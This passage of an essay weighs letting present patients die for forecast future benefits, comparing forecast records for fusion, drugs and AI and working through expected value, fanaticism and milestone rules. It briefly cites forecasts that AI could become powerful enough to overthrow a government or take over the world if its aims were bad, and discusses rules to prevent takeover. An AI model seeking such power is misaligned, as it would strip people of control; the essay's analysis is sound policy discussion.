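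The arrival date also affects whether the hospital can justify its choice to the ten. Suppose a city of a million people adopts a rule, before anyone falls ill, that the doses will go to the laboratory. If the technology is a year away, the rule cuts each resident's risk of dying from 100 in a million to ten in a million, so the ten who later die had the same reason as everyone else to accept it. If the technology is 100 years away, the rule only adds to the risk of people alive now, and the hospital has to ask the ten to die for the benefit of people in the future.

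That makes the one-year case by far the easiest to defend. The 20-year case is harder, but a tenfold difference in lives is large, and many of the 100 may already be in primary school. In the 100-year case, someone can reasonably believe that all lives matter equally and still think a hospital has no right to demand so much of ten patients, though they might admire the ten for volunteering.

The number of people who benefit is a less reliable guide when each later person gains only a little. Suppose the technology would spare 100,000 people a week of illness each, and each of the ten patients would live another 40 years if saved now. The later people would gain about 1,900 years of health in total, while the ten would lose 400 years of life, so a planner who counts only the total would let the ten die. A planner who compares people one at a time would save the ten no matter when the later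 benefits would arrive, and so would most doctors.

The choice may also come up more than once. Suppose that when the technology is ready in 20 years, the hospital can either use it to save the 100 or give it to another laboratory, which will save 1,000 people 20 years later, and so on without end. Someone who counts every life equally will withhold it each time, and nobody will ever be saved. Discounting future lives at 3% a year doesn't help, because the number of people who could be saved grows by about 12% a year. The hospital would have to decide at the start how many times to wait, and then keep to that decision when it has 100 dying patients in its wards and an offer to save 1,000 others.

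## How sure must a forecast be before it justifies a sacrifice?

In the example of the ten doses, the laboratory was certain to succeed. Real hospitals have only forecasts, and if they let ten patients die because of a wrong one, the deaths achieve nothing. How much weight a forecast deserves depends partly on how accurate similar forecasts have been, and that record is very different for fusion, drugs and AI.

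### How earlier forecasts turned out

Fusion has usually taken longer than its supporters expected. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Under a 1976 American government plan, a demonstration reactor would be running by about 1990 with the largest budget considered, but might never run with the smallest. Actual budgets fell well short of the largest one, so the delay doesn't prove that the physicists were wrong about the science. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental reactor in France, they expected to switch it on in 2016. Its managers now plan to begin research in 2034.

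Forecasts for drugs are more reliable because thousands of earlier drugs have gone through the same three phases of trials. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used 406,038 trial records from 2000 to 2015, covering more than 21,000 compounds. The last column of the table is the product of the success rates for the three phases.

| Drug is about to start | Typical length of phase (years) | Chance of passing it | Chance of eventual approval |
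|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1.6 | 38.8% | 8.7% |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 | 38.2% | 22.5% |
| Phase 3 | 3.8 | 59.0% | 59.0% |

Another analysis, cited in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, covers 7,455 drug programmes and gives a similar overall rate of 9.6%, but only 6.2% for psychiatric drugs. Even rates from large datasets need checking. In a *Corrigendum* (2018), Wong and colleagues replaced some of their published rates for the later phases because a spreadsheet problem had made them wrong.

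Early results can greatly refine these averages. For example, the 77% chance of approval for the melanoma drugs in trials alongside ipilimumab was based on past cancer drugs to which more than 13.8% of phase 2 patients had responded. Only 2.5% of the other past drugs won approval.

Nobody can calculate such a rate for AGI, because there are no earlier cases. Forecasters have tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the forecast, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the recent move to earlier dates reflects real learning. Forecasts of how AI will score on particular tests are easier to check, and lately most have underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how skilled forecasters underestimated progress on two difficult tests in a 2021 contest, and did so again in a follow-up. AI experts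 underestimated it even more.

The errors have since grown. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

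According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The boldest public predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But this small site picks predictions because they were loud, so its count is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

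Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. So people have recently underestimated what AI can do, but not how soon it will change the economy. Forecasts of economic change are often the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to give something up.

### What AI forecasters expect in late 2026

In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

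Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both forecasts could be right, because an AI that matches a typical person at most mental tasks could exist in 2027 and still leave many jobs to people for another 13 years.

The table also includes forecasts from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano's interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), and the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad timelines*. The first two assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

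| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 (an earlier estimate) |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI is powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil | AI research speeds up so much that AI surpasses every human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
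| Ord | AI could take over the world if its aims were bad, and doubles the speed of scientific progress | 50% by 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

A small change in the wording of a question can alter a forecast as much as the choice of forecaster. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. They did not give a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated until 2116, although the second seems to follow from the first.

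Forecasts can also change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead left their dates almost unchanged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident" in them. Less than three months later, they and their colleagues concluded that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their forecast mainly because of a report by METR, a group that tests AI models, on how fast Anthropic was making progress. They took this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%.

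In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are revising their forecasts too fast. Some calculations supporting the new dates use informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers how many colleagues or how much computing power they would give up to keep the newest AI, and their answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli adds that AI could take over AI research and still struggle with other work, where training data is harder to collect.

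### Planning for a wide range of dates

Given this disagreement, Ord thinks planners should take a wide range of dates seriously. Someone who sides with one group of experts has to assume that the other group is missing something, when their own group may well be the one missing something. The experts are also less definite than their headline dates suggest. Ord cites a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, made before the November revision. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI to become as good as top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

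Ord's own range is even wider. He gives about a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, a 20% chance within five, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

He warns against picking the most convenient date just because the experts can't rule it out, which is like a mayor hearing that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting until the experts agree, which may not happen until AI has already transformed the world.

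Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But if there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before then, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same figures weaken the case for a sacrifice that helps only if AI arrives within five years, because it has an 80% chance of achieving nothing.

The argument from disagreement is strongest when the experts have equally good records and are answering the same question. Neither condition quite holds for AI, so planners should give more weight to people who have forecast well. But August's confident forecast lasted less than three months, which is a good reason to keep the range wide.

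### When a small chance is enough

Suppose the ten doses would go to a laboratory testing a drug that will save 100 people if it wins approval. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. If the sacrifice costs C lives and success would save B, the sacrifice has a higher expected value than treating the ten when

p × B > C, or p > C/B.

Here the chance of success, p, has to be above 10%. By Wong and colleagues' success rates, a drug about to start phase 1 falls just short, because it would save 8.7 people on average. A drug about to start phase 2 would save 22.5 on average, which is enough.

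The chance of success needed to justify a sacrifice shrinks as the promised benefit grows. If a technology might save ten billion lives, any chance above one in a billion would justify letting the ten die. Anyone who can describe a big enough benefit could then demand almost any sacrifice, a result philosophers call fanaticism.

One response is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero. But if a factory exposes each of a million people to a one in 20,000 risk of death, about 50 of them will die, even though Buffon's rule would count each person's risk as zero.

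A better response is that nobody can estimate such small chances well. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) got 0.4% by multiplying the chances of ten steps, such as inventing the right algorithms (60%) and running AI for less than $25 an hour (16%). Ten steps with a chance of 58% each would give the same result, but raising each chance to 80% would give 11%, which is 27 times as high. They accept that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, but they defend each estimate. It is too early to know whether they were right. The drug rates also come from multiplication, but each one summarises thousands of real trials, while these ten estimates are mostly judgements.

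If a careful estimate of 0.4% can be so sensitive to its assumptions, an estimate of one in a billion is close to meaningless. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit can still justify a small, recoverable cost, such as paying researchers to find out whether the chance is real, but it shouldn't lead a hospital to let patients die.

### A certain loss for a possible gain

In an expected-value calculation, ten certain deaths count the same as a 10% chance of 100 deaths. Many people would give more weight to the certain loss, especially when they know who will suffer it. If the certain loss counts w times as much, the required chance becomes w × C/B. With w at 3, the laboratory needs a 30% chance of success, so only a drug about to start phase 3 qualifies. With w at 6, it needs a 60% chance, and no drug in the table qualifies.

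Not knowing whether anybody will die seems to justify some extra weight for the ten, though not knowing only who will die is a poor reason, as it was for the rule of rescue. If the laboratory has a 10% chance of saving 100 people, it will probably save nobody, so if the hospital treats the ten instead, probably nobody will die as a result. The extra weight can't be unlimited, because in one case out of ten, 100 people die who could have lived.

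The hospital might instead argue that the ten would have accepted the gamble in advance. Suppose the million residents of a city know that ten of them will need the doses this month and another 100 will need the new drug next year, but not which ones. If the doses go to the ten patients, each resident has a 100 in a million chance of dying. If the doses go to a laboratory with a 22.5% chance of success, the risk falls to 87.5 in a million (10 + 77.5), so everyone has a reason to agree. If the laboratory's chance of success is only 8.7%, the risk rises to 101.3 in a million, so no one has a reason to agree.

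Agreeing in advance answers the complaint that the city unfairly singled out the ten, but only if they all faced the same gamble. Someone who already has the disease when the city votes has much more to lose than a healthy neighbour. The city also has to be honest about the odds, because agreeing to a 59% chance doesn't mean agreeing to an 8.7% one.

In most real cases nobody asks the people who lose out, and officials only suppose that they would have agreed. Volunteers in drug trials do agree, and they can still leave whenever they like, even if that makes the trial less useful to later patients. If volunteers may back out of an agreement they made, it is hard to see why a dying patient should be held to an agreement that officials only assumed.

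Compensation, the usual remedy for a bad gamble, is also impossible once someone has died. If a government takes £500 from every household to prepare for a technology that never comes, it can return the money with interest. So a forecast that justifies a temporary tax may be far too weak to justify refusing someone life-saving treatment.

However, deaths that happen because nobody prepared for a cure are also permanent. Permanence is a reason to delay a decision only if better information will arrive in time and fewer people will die in the meantime.

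### Who makes the forecast?

The people who know most about a technology often gain if others make sacrifices for it. An AI company that wants a city's scarce electricity for a data centre has a reason to promise a cure for cancer soon. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a forecast from the head of Google DeepMind, a company that would profit from AGI. Others have the opposite interest, such as the maker of an old drug, who gains if people think its replacement is a long way off.

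A forecast isn't wrong just because the forecaster has a stake in it. Company leaders have recently forecast AI more accurately than independent forecasters, perhaps because they see new models first. Forecasters also don't always predict what would suit their company. Sanders worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote the 0.4% estimate. In 2025, Erdil told Patel that AGI was about three decades away, even though he was launching a company to automate all work.

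Decision-makers should therefore listen to forecasters who have a stake in the outcome, but shouldn't let them decide who goes without. One way to test their sincerity is to ask them to share the risk. Suppose a company says that its drug has a 60% chance of approval and asks a health service to divert £10 million from present patients to prepare for it. The service could ask the company to repay the money if the drug fails. If the company believes its own forecast, it expects this guarantee to cost £4 million on average. If the true chance is 8.7%, the guarantee costs £9.1 million on average, and the company has good reason to refuse. A small company might refuse because it can't afford the risk, so a refusal doesn't prove dishonesty.

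### A milestone rule and a fixed plan

The health service can also wait for evidence before asking for the whole sacrifice. Suppose a drug is about to start three years of phase 2 trials, followed by four years of phase 3. Patients will need special clinics to receive it, which have no other use. Each year of building takes money from present patients, who lose 100 QALYs as a result. If the drug is approved, each year of building will have created enough places to gain 400 QALYs.

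The service could build for all seven years whatever happens, start now but stop if the drug fails phase 2, or build nothing until the drug passes phase 2.

| Plan | Average cost (QALYs) | Average gain (QALYs) | Average net result | Wasted if the drug fails phase 2 | Wasted if it fails phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for seven years regardless | 700 | 631 | −69 | 700 | 700 |
| Start now, stop if phase 2 fails | 453 | 631 | +178 | 300 | 700 |
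| Start only after phase 2 succeeds | 153 | 361 | +208 | 0 | 400 |

At the start, the drug has a 22.5% chance of approval, so a year of building gains 90 QALYs on average and loses 100. If the drug passes phase 2, its chance of approval rises to 59% and the average gain rises to 236. Waiting is also better for present patients. They have a 77.5% chance of losing 700 QALYs with no benefit under the fixed plan, compared with a 16% chance of losing 400 under the last plan.

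But if the service waits and the drug succeeds, it will have four years' worth of clinics instead of seven, and patients will gain 1,200 fewer QALYs from the drug. Starting now would be better if each year of building gained more than 444 QALYs, though the service should still stop if phase 2 fails. The service could reduce the loss from waiting by buying the land and training a few staff early, so that it can build faster after a good result.

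Phase 2 of drug trials is a useful milestone because researchers know how often drugs that pass it are later approved. No AI test has a record like that, since AI has not yet transformed an economy. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, a government that plans to change pensions or job training should watch wages and job vacancies instead of test scores.

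Rules meant to prevent an AI takeover can't wait for that kind of damage, so they have to depend on what AI can do in tests. If Christiano is right, there may be less than a year to act, so much of the preparation has to come before the milestone. A rule should name a milestone that outsiders can measure. "AGI" would be a poor choice, because approaching it, as Ord describes it, is like walking up a mountain into a cloud, and hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud.

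Restrictions also need an end date, after which they lapse unless new evidence justifies renewing them. Suppose officials see a 50% chance that a cure is on its way, with an arrival rate of 0.3 a year, and a 50% chance that it will never come. After five years without a cure, the chance that it is on its way has fallen to 18%. A restriction that was fair at the start may no longer be fair, and without an end date officials could keep putting off the benefit forever.

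Compensation works best when it comes with the restriction, because people who go without shouldn't have to wait to see whether the forecast was right. A household can receive money, and a patient denied a reserve antibiotic can receive the best alternative treatment. No compensation is enough for a patient who will die without the drug, so a fair restriction would normally exempt that patient. A hospital that wants all ten doses for its laboratory would have to ask for volunteers.
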